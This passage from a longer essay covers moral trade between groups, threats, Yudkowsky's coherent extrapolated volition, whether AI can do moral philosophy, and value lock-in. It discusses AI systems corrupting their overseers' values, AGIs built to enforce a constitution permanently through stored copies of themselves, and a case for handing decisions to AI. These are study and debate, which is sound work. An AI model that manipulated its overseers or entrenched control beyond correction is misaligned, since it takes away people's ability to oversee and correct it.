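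Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suggest a way out, which is to pay for something that everyone values a little. Imagine that a million people own one galaxy each. Each of them most wants to fill it with simulations of themselves, and values a galaxy of flourishing strangers only a thousandth as much. If they act separately, each gets 1 unit. If they all choose flourishing strangers, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units.

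But anyone who breaks the agreement while the others keep it loses 0.001 and gains 1, so everyone is tempted to break it. A contract that requires every signature fails if a single person refuses. If it requires only 90% of them, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't sign. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people to pay for such goods.

This solution needs some moral agreement, since people who valued nothing in common would have nothing to fund together. People might also fund something less valuable because it appeals to a smaller, closer group. Suppose a nationalist values each unit of resources at 0.01 when it benefits the nation and at 0.0001 when it benefits everyone. If each person contributes one unit, the nationalist values a national project funded by a billion nationalists at 10 million, and a global project funded by all 10 billion people at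 only 1 million. The nationalist will therefore prefer the national project.

### Threats and bans

Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat.

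Carrying them out would be worse. Suppose that a fraction *t* of all resources goes to making things as bad as possible, that people use the rest perfectly, and that a unit of bad weighs *w* times as much as a unit of good. The future is then worth

*V* = (1 − *t*) − *w* × *t*.

If *t* is 1% and goods and bads weigh the same, the future is worth 0.98. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, it is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. With MacAskill's weights of four to ten, it is worth between 0.95 and 0.89. Threats on this scale would therefore do limited damage, though at a weight of ten they would keep an otherwise perfect future from being near-best.

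Nobody knows how likely such threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem closely. They also say that few people publish on it, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. The law already forbids blackmail and threats of violence, but it is hard to define which demands to forbid. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented the worst threats.

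A majority can harm a minority without threatening anyone. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't especially value but a minority values highly. A majority that was content with the Milky Way could similarly outlaw the best experiences in every other galaxy and lose almost nothing by doing so. A minority might be able to trade for permission, much as an independent senator with the deciding vote may support the government's main bills in return for one favoured policy. But this requires rules that allow such deals and a majority that is willing to negotiate over the ban.

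### Which theories do well

Forethought's essay estimates the prospects of reaching a mostly-great future through trade under different types of moral theory. The middle column of its table gives the estimates for the case where a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| If the correct theory is | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
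| bounded, counting goods and bads jointly, with bads not much heavier | likely | likely |
| bounded, counting them jointly, with bads much heavier | unlikely | likely |
| bounded, counting them separately | unlikely | likely |
| linear, with bads not much heavier | uncertain, and unlikely if rivals want the same resources | unlikely, unless hybrid goods are available |
| linear, with bads much heavier | unlikely | unlikely, unless hybrid goods are available |

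The top row is the easygoing case, where trade is hardly needed. Trade helps most on the other bounded views, but only if people can prevent threats. It may not help much on linear views, where the target is narrowest. Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future.

The table also suggests a precaution, which is to set aside a few galaxies for groups whose views are easily satisfied. If a hundred such groups received one galaxy each, people with a linear view who controlled the rest would lose only one part in 200 million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should aim to satisfy these groups' views, though how much this matters depends on how we compare bounded theories with linear ones.

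### Knowing what to ask for

Groups can divide the galaxies without knowing whether common-sense utopia or total utilitarianism is right, but each group has to understand its own values well enough to know what to keep and what to sell. Someone who now cares only about the Milky Way might sell every claim beyond it, then become a total utilitarian after further thought and find that they had given away almost everything they now value.

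The utilitarians need to know less when they make the deal, since they can ask for as many galaxies as possible before working out what wellbeing is or which minds have the most of it. They will need those answers later, because if they fill their galaxies with lives that achieve only 1% of the possible value, they will get 1% of what they bargained for. Ord is fairly optimistic that moral trade would improve the world even if nobody had the right view, because he thinks people's views probably cluster near it. That is much less reassuring if only a narrow range of futures is very good, since people whose views are close to the correct one could still miss most of the possible value.

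Waiting for more knowledge can also make agreement harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who bargained now might be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of, whereas very rich people might have only linear wants left and be much harder to satisfy. People today also don't know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing to commit to a widely accepted way of reflecting than they would be once they knew whose values it favoured.

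## Specifying a way of finding out instead of an answer

People could agree on a method for answering questions such as whether happiness machines are better than rich human lives, then carry it out and act on the result. They would have to trust the method, but they would not need to settle what is valuable first. Writers on artificial intelligence have worked out the most detailed proposals, because anyone who builds a machine far more capable than people has to decide what goals to give it.

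### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that programmers should have a superintelligent machine work out what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than give it a list of moral principles. He argued that people have hundreds of separate drives, so a list of ten principles would leave out most of what they care about, and nobody could correct the programmers' mistakes later.

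Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

The machine would start from information about everyone now alive, such as complete scans of their brains or rougher models of their minds. It would then predict how their wishes would change under four conditions:

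- They know more, as Fred would if he could see inside both boxes.
- They think faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
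- They have spent longer growing up together. The prediction covers how people argue with and influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to find out what program humanity would want to run and then replace itself with that program, rather than directly produce a plan for the galaxies. The replacement might be a different AI, a constitution or a procedure for making laws. If people wanted none of this, the machine would shut itself down. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the result as the program with the most coherent support among all the moral views that people might settle on after reflection.

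### When the idealised wishes conflict

Yudkowsky did not expect everyone's extrapolated wishes to match. He wanted the machine to give a wish less weight if it was hard to predict, if it contradicted the person's other wishes, or if the person would not understand it today. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could therefore block a weak, confused one held by 60%. If we score each wish from 0 to 1 for strength and clarity and multiply by the percentage of people who hold it, the minority's wish might get 10 × 0.9 = 9 points and the majority's 60 × 0.1 = 6.

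The machine would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them.

These rules would often leave the main question unanswered. If the extrapolated wishes of 45% of people strongly favoured happiness machines and those of another 45% strongly favoured rich human lives, there would be no coherent wish for the AI to act on. It could still prevent torture if nearly everyone opposed torture, and it would keep both options open.

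Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules two days after writing them down. He decided they belonged in a finished society and not in the starting method, because people who must compromise about everything can hardly agree to stop compromising. A clear enough majority should be able to rewrite the method completely. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to escape, but it also makes the definition of "clear enough" more important.

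A simpler plan would be to give each person their own extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because nobody could undo it, since separate individuals could never revise the rules for how their wishes interact. Starting with humanity as a whole would still let humanity decide later to let everyone go their own way. He also worried that extrapolating only an infant's own wishes could lead to something very strange, because there may be nothing in a six-month-old's mind that points towards becoming an adult human.

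His best argument for including everyone is about fairness between enemies. He imagined that al-Qaeda members were building the machine, sincerely feared making a mistake, and asked what advice they would give an atheist doing the same work. They could not expect the atheist to follow the Quran. They could advise him to use a method that can correct his deepest errors and to include the whole world in it, and he would give them the same advice. Each side might accept this because it expects the other to change its mind after enough reflection. If neither does, they have to go back to bargaining.

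Yudkowsky also considered a safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might have vetoed it out of horror at interracial marriage. The judge would have to tell moral progress from moral disaster, and could easily mistake one for the other.

### Telling a machine to do what is right

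In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the name *indirect normativity* to the general strategy of specifying a process for arriving at a moral standard and leaving a machine to carry it out. He reasoned that a machine with better judgement than ours would be more likely to find the right answer, so we should leave as much of the thinking to it as we can.

Besides Yudkowsky's proposal, Bostrom discussed telling the machine to do whatever is morally right and relying on its intelligence to work out what that is. Nobody would then have to predict the wishes of billions of people, but the instruction makes sense only if there are moral facts, and those facts may be unwelcome. If hedonism is true, the machine might turn everything, including us, into devices for producing happiness.

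A third version combines the two by having the machine choose, from the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's extrapolated volition favours. Bostrom also suggested using almost everything to produce bliss and keeping a small reserve, such as the Milky Way, which is similar to the bargain with the utilitarians.

All three versions leave choices to the programmers. Bostrom asked whose wishes should count, and mentioned people with severe dementia, the dead, animals and digital minds. A programmer who includes animals from the start has already taken a side on one of the questions the process was supposed to answer.

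### Why Dai wants to understand philosophy first

Each of these proposals needs a machine that reasons well about ethics. Dai doubts that we could recognise or build one, because we don't understand how good philosophical reasoning works, a subject he calls *metaphilosophy*. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five routes to a good future. One requires solving metaphilosophy, and two others depend on machines learning from people or obeying them.

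In reply to comments on the post, Dai explained why he didn't expect AI to close the gap by itself. Solving metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so a machine that is poor at philosophy will be poor at this too. Companies also earn more by improving AI's technical ability than its philosophical ability. AI could therefore speed up technology much more than it speeds up our understanding of what to use technology for.

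He has since described what might go wrong when a well-behaved AI system acts for a person at a time of very rapid change. The system has to decide which alliances to join, how to bargain, how to treat other AI systems and whether to grant requests that may be harmful. Many of these decisions raise philosophical questions. The person may be no better than the system at answering them, and the system may not be able to predict what the person would say after years of thought.

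Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He thought if AI systems stay open to correction and enough of the people overseeing them care about philosophy, those people will solve the philosophical problems in time. Dai replied that AI systems might corrupt those people's values first, on purpose or by accident, since even a question from a system could change the person answering it. If companies kept control of the systems to protect users from this, that power might corrupt the companies.

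Shah also gave a reason to expect AI to narrow the gap. Animals can do some technology but no philosophy, and humans can only just do philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy than in technology. He admitted that this intuition was fragile. Dai conceded that his arguments against relying on correctable AI were not conclusive.

In 2026 Dai discussed the problem with Moorhouse on a Forethought podcast. They considered whether AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science, and whether very persuasive AI is a serious threat. They also discussed "illegible problems", which are crucially important issues that almost nobody has noticed. These are especially hard for a method of inquiry to deal with, because people can't test it on questions they have never thought to ask. Dai and Moorhouse also considered whether a good future requires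 philosophical agreement at all, or only well-designed institutions.

### Three replies to Dai

Some researchers think philosophical mistakes will do fairly little harm over the next century. People once argued that we must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI, because the answers would be fixed from then on. If the answers can be changed later, most of the work can wait, and researchers can concentrate on keeping AI under control. But this estimate of harm covers a *subjective* century, a hundred years' worth of thought and events as the participants experience them. Machines that think a hundred times as fast as people could get through that in one calendar year.

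Others object that Dai's demand is too broad to guide anyone's work. Nobody can set out to solve all of philosophy, and people may be able to secure 80% or 90% of the future's value by combining some philosophy with politics and moral trade. A narrower programme is easier to carry out, but someone has to decide which problems to leave out, and if our judgement is poor, we may leave out the ones that matter most. The 80% or 90% figure also depends on trade working well, which is least likely on linear views.

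The British philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science like mathematics, which also makes progress without laboratories, through small contributions from thousands of researchers. In his view, philosophy's methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. If he is right, an AI system that becomes very good at science may well become good at philosophy too.

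Dai answers that we can write down much of how mathematics and science work. Mathematicians have axioms for set theory, and Solomonoff induction is a formal model of ideal learning from data. Philosophers have nothing comparable. Michael Dickens adds that this is almost true by definition, because once people find a reliable way to study a question, as they did in physics, they stop calling it philosophy.

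Whether mistakes in philosophy become visible matters more than whether we call it a science. An AI system that thought 2 + 2 was 5 would soon fail at its work, but one with a false theory of wellbeing could run a civilisation smoothly for ever. A commenter on Dai's post gave the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, which physicists use with great precision although its mathematical foundations remain unsettled. The example suggests that people may not need to solve every deep problem before they act. But physicists knew they could rely on the theory because experiments confirmed its predictions, and nobody can run an experiment like that to test the value of happiness machines.

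### AI as a moral philosopher

In 2026, AI systems found major new mathematical proofs that a computer could check step by step, so mathematicians didn't have to trust the systems' judgement or even follow the whole argument.

A computer could check Arrhenius's impossibility theorem in the same way. It would confirm that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all five of his conditions, but it could not show which condition to give up. Moral arguments start from premises that some people reject, and we have no independent way to test those premises.

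Researchers can still test whether AI moral judgements are consistent, or compare them with human ones. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher. Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

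*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) reports a serious weakness in how AI models make moral decisions. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they were more inclined to favour doing nothing, even when acting would do more good. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could advise for or against the same act depending on whether the question was about doing it or refraining from it. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

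These models are old, and later ones may well do better. But neither study measures moral truth. Readers can prefer well-written advice that is wrong, and a model could be perfectly consistent while defending a terrible theory.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One argument for this is that humans can do some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and AI developers could aim for philosophical ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast.

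The essay describes two plans. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. For example, many readers can see that Parfit is a great philosopher without being able to write like him.

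A small error rate could add up over many generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and nobody repaired any failures, the chance of the standards still being sound after 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In an episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that systems evaluating their successors would work as well as the plan requires. Another question raised in the episode was whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than any human.

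The second plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train many AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones moral questions.

But two systems could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics. One might accept the Repugnant Conclusion because the total view is simple, while the other rejects it because it conflicts with a strong intuition. Success in forecasting wouldn't show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this and suggests trusting the systems where they agree.

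Agreement between two systems is better evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each system answers 70% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they are right in about 84% of the cases where they agree (49 out of 58). If they learned the same errors from the same human writing, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that they are right stays at 70%.

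In the example of the civilisation with three plans for its star systems, a method beats a compromise worth 6 out of 10 only if it finds the right theory more than 60% of the time. The estimate in *Can AI do philosophy?* only just reaches that level, and it covers only what is possible in principle. The chance that developers would build such a system and that people would follow its advice must be lower. The essay also makes a more modest claim, that even AI which misses the right answers will probably come closer to them than humans do. How much that would help depends on how close to the right answers we need to be.

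### Choosing the method is already a moral choice

Yudkowsky acknowledged the main difficulty with his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought different starting methods might lead to different results, each the best by its own standards, and he was content with any result that was a good place to live. But the original disagreement was about whether happiness machines make a good place to live.

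The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an ideal version of you would value. The view is easy to apply to Fred and the boxes, because Fred has a clear goal and is only wrong about a fact. But most people's desires conflict, so idealising them also means deciding which desires take priority.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world filled with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns compute something that the present Carlsmith has no concept of. It is probably not conscious, though galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may simply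 have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith.

A moral realist can treat this as a question about evidence. Suppose the world of light is worth a thousand times as much as the puppies if galaxy Joe is right, and nothing if he is wrong. Then even a 1% chance that he is right favours the light. An antirealist can't reason this way so easily. On the view Carlsmith is examining, galaxy Joe is right only if he is the ideal version that counts, and until we settle whether he is, there is nothing for him to be right about.

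Much smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she may "really" value egoism, and if it doesn't, she may be protecting herself from an insight. Afterwards she would approve of having read it, but this doesn't settle the question, because brainwashed people can also approve of having been brainwashed.

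Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right process, and finds problems with each:

- Complete information alone does not settle how to weigh conflicting desires, and people may end up in different places if they learn the same things in a different order.
- People's present preferences about how to reflect may conflict too, and may be mistaken.
- The preferences they would have after ideal reflection can't define ideal reflection without going round in a circle.

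Extra checks don't solve the problem. Even if a hundred copies of a person had to approve each step after a thousand years of thought, one could still ask for more copies, more time or another group to check the first.

Reflection can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks almost all of his plausible ideal selves would reject certain things, such as torturing cats. He would happily take advice from a version of himself who had seen more of the world, though he would trust that version less as it became harder to understand. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject such a self. But anyone who keeps this right is using the method only for advice, and still decides by their present values, with any flaws those values have.

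More recently, Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. He thinks developers should try to build systems that extend our concepts to new cases in ways we would endorse on reflection. In his view, this doesn't require solving every deep philosophical problem first, and the harder part will be getting capable systems to reason this way instead of in some alien way.

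### Whether to leave such decisions to AI

AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. On the 25th, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate about whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box." According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report said some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans.

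Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". As Castro reported, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

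Two of Amodei's rivals, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had also spoken up for human control, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", as The Straits Times summarised their views. Amodei called rival AI leaders' positions "vibes-based", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei's criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

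None of these leaders openly defended rule by AI. Bentham's Bulldog makes the fullest case for handing over important decisions, and thinks that AI may be less prone than humans to the philosophical errors that could eliminate nearly all of the future's value. Yudkowsky, by contrast, saw an advantage in his method because humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside god, since the machine would act on humanity's own extrapolated wishes.

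Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it carry out particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thinks more independence for AI is often clearly desirable. Moral inquiry doesn't clearly belong to either category. Asking an AI system which theory of wellbeing is right resembles asking it to design a drug. But doctors can test a drug on patients, whereas people who accepted the system's answer might commit whole galaxies to it because of an argument none of them could check. A democratic vote could make that decision legitimate without making the answer more likely to be right.

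## Value lock-in and the choices that cannot wait

People who commit their civilisation to the wrong theory of wellbeing can recover if they notice the mistake and can still change course. Suppose the mistake halves the value of every century until somebody corrects it, and the civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries. If people correct it after three centuries, they lose the value of one and a half centuries, or 0.015% of the total. If they can never correct it, they lose 50%. Leaving ethics unsolved therefore does little harm relative to the whole future if people can correct their mistakes early, although the correction does not compensate those who lived through the bad centuries. It matters a great deal to the whole future whether people make their values permanent before or after they understand them.

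### A state that people can hardly leave

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon set. One of his examples is ancient China, where, as the video channel A Happier World retells it, a long period of war was also a time of philosophical experiment known as the hundred schools of thought. Confucians, who taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to authority, competed with Taoists, Mohists and Legalists. According to *Hundred schools of thought*, a reader's notes on the subject, the Qin dynasty tried to lock in Legalism and failed, but the Han dynasty succeeded with Confucianism.

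The historian Yuri Pines's *Envisioning Eternal Empire* gives some support to this account. It traces the Chinese empire's long life to thinkers of the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), who worked out many of its ideals before it existed. The empire was founded in 221 BCE, and ideas from that one unsettled period shaped society for more than two thousand years, but the empire ended in 1911.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define value lock-in more exactly. Before a global lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

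MacAskill quotes this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and thinks it is the best available, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests that nobody can get out, whereas a dictator might be able to change his mind but never do so. There is also no sharp line between locking in values and making some of them more likely to last. He prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and make the future predictably better or worse.

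### What could make values last

Until now, nobody has been able to control the distant future. Rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and the institutions they left drifted from their original purpose. Wars, inventions and natural disasters disrupted what remained. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, might remove most of these obstacles within a few decades.

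Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main argument concerns institutions that enforce their own rules. Imagine a world government that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. As Forethought summarises the argument, it could proceed as follows:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AGI control of the government, or build police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from making machines that don't.
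3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether the working systems still have the same goals.

The last step matters most because it deals with gradual drift. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries that didn't trust each other could use the same method to enforce a treaty if they could inspect each other's machines.

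The rulers themselves might not have to die, because medicine could end ageing or they could live on as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, such a regime might never have ended.

Even rulers who die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be artificial, so somebody will choose what they want, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with this power would not need to spy on a population designed to love him. Free societies could also lose a source of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and people with better views replace them, and morality may advance the same way. If parents everywhere gave their children the moral views of the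 day, new generations would no longer bring new views.

Fewer shocks would also come from outside. No new technology could surprise a civilisation that had already made every important discovery, and such a civilisation could predict and manage most natural disasters. A world government would have no rivals to conquer it or show its citizens another way to live. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that countries might strengthen global governance for good reasons, such as managing dangerous technologies or stopping an arms race, and then find that the resulting constitution lasted for an extremely long time.

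*Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) argues that even without a single government, the first claims on space might be permanent, because star systems may be very easy to defend. Attackers would have to cross light-years to hit their targets, while defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, even an auction of star systems would give a lasting advantage to whoever was richest when settlement began. Settlement could become possible soon after AGI. MacAskill cites an estimate that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

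### The arithmetic of permanence

History seems to show that no regime lasts, and a simple calculation supports this. If *r₁* is the chance that a regime falls in its first century, *r₂* the chance that it falls in its second if it survives the first, and so on, its chance of lasting *n* centuries is

(1 − *r₁*) × (1 − *r₂*) × … × (1 − *rₙ*).

At a constant 10% per century, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

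But a regime can use its time in power to make itself safer. Suppose its risk of falling is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that. Its chance of surviving indefinitely is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. The chance stays this high because the risks add up to only 20% (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …), and the chance that the regime ever falls can't be more than their sum.

MacAskill calls this kind of process *lock-in escape velocity*. In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to keep it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. They need to get through only 10 stages to last 10,000 years, and 17 to last a million, with, say, a 5% chance of failing at each stage.

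| Risk of losing power | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every century | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 10% at first, halving every century | 81% | 81% |
| 10% at first, halving until it reaches 0.1% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 5% per stage, each stage twice as long as the last | 60% | 42% |

In the third row, a risk of one in a thousand per century hardly matters for the first 10,000 years but makes survival for a million years extremely unlikely. Whether permanence is possible therefore depends on whether some small risk always remains. In the last row, the regime will eventually fall, but it could control most of what happens before then.

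Value lock-in could begin long before anyone has the technology to complete it. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already started it. If the United States led the development of AGI and built its liberal values into lasting institutions, its eighteenth-century constitution would have helped shape the far future.

### Too early or too late

People can make their values permanent too early, before they understand them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that if developers had trained AI systems in the 1960s, the systems could have had moral defects that many people at the time would have seen no problem with. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can specify everything people want, so whoever writes down an AI system's goals will leave out things that people later recognise as important. For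 instance, systems built in 2026 might give too little weight to digital minds and be too entrenched to change by the time people understood this in 2050.

The opposite mistake is to make nothing permanent and let values spread through competition alone. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns that cultures can spread because they win wars, attract immigrants or have more children, none of which makes their values better. He describes a *lock-in paradox* in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as certain forms of free speech, to prevent one set of values from taking over completely.

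*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how good behaviour could undermine itself without such rules. In the model, some people are selfish, others cooperate only if others do, and people can choose to use AI that is bound to act morally. This AI helps sustain cooperation at first, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so their share of the population grows. In the basic version of the model, demand for moral AI eventually disappears. A small chance of bypassing the moral constraint can make the AI more attractive, but it then stays in use longer, and the cooperators' share can fall even further.

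In another possible outcome of the model, both kinds of people use moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, so cooperation depends on a rule that everybody helps to enforce. This result is theoretical, and real people may not behave like either type, but it illustrates why MacAskill thinks a completely hands-off approach would fail.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself lock in everyone's values. He accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central control would do so much faster. He also suspects that many people favour such control because they think they already know the best values and fear that these would lose a fair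 contest.

Forethought gives an example of a well-meant safeguard that would do more harm than good. In it, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and give the authorities more control, which would lower the value of the future by 5% from then on. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 1, then refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95.

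This comparison assumes that the government lasts forever. If it has a chance *s* of lasting forever, and otherwise ends soon enough for its effects to be negligible, the expected loss is 5% × *s*. The government is then worth having if *s* is below 20%. A regime with a constant 10% risk of falling each century would be well below that threshold, but one whose risk halved every century would be above it. People therefore need to know how hard emergency powers will be to take back before they grant them.

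### The danger of being certain

Someone who believes ethics is solved has a strong reason to make the solution permanent. Suppose the future is worth 1 if the right values guide it forever and 0 if they don't. A ruler who is 99% sure of her own values expects 0.99 from locking them in. If she thinks an open society has an 80% chance of settling on the right values, she expects only 0.8 from keeping society open. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in your values might even seem "morally reckless", since fascists could take over later. A fascist could make the same argument for locking in fascism, citing the risk that liberal democrats take over.

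The ruler's calculation is valid, but her confidence may not be justified. If ten groups are each 99% sure of theories that contradict one another, at least nine of them are wrong. Whichever group seizes power first will think it is protecting the truth, but unless groups with the right theory are more likely to win, it has at most a 10% chance of being right. By the standards of the correct theory, all ten would then do better to leave the matter open.

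Pope Innocent III was presumably sure of his theology when he began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill reports that the crusade killed about 200,000 of them and that the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also imagines a future religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can ever shake his faith. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to do the same with their moral views. People who expected a moral argument to change their minds could also irrevocably commit their resources to their current aims before hearing it.

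A society that had found the correct moral theory would still have reason to keep some doubt. Suppose hedonism is true and a civilisation has locked it in. An AI adviser might accept a faulty argument that some new kind of mind feels twice as much pleasure as the old kind, and the civilisation might then fill its galaxies with minds that feel almost nothing. If it had stopped all debate to protect hedonism, there might be nobody left who could find the error.

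### Surviving now and correcting later

One answer to these dangers is to concentrate on survival. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations who know more about ethics can decide what to do, including whether humanity should continue. According to this *option-value argument*, people today don't need to solve ethics, or even know whether the future will be good.

The post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have the power or the wish to correct it, because a society with both would probably not have become so terrible. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect indifferent or malicious agents to cause most future harm, and such agents would make worse decisions than we could now. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes that the argument ensures people act on worries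 about suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on any moral aim.

Some invented numbers show how much the objection matters. Suppose that settling space is equally likely to be good, worth 1, or bad, worth −1, and that staying at home is worth 0. If later generations always found out which and acted on it, the future would be worth

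0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

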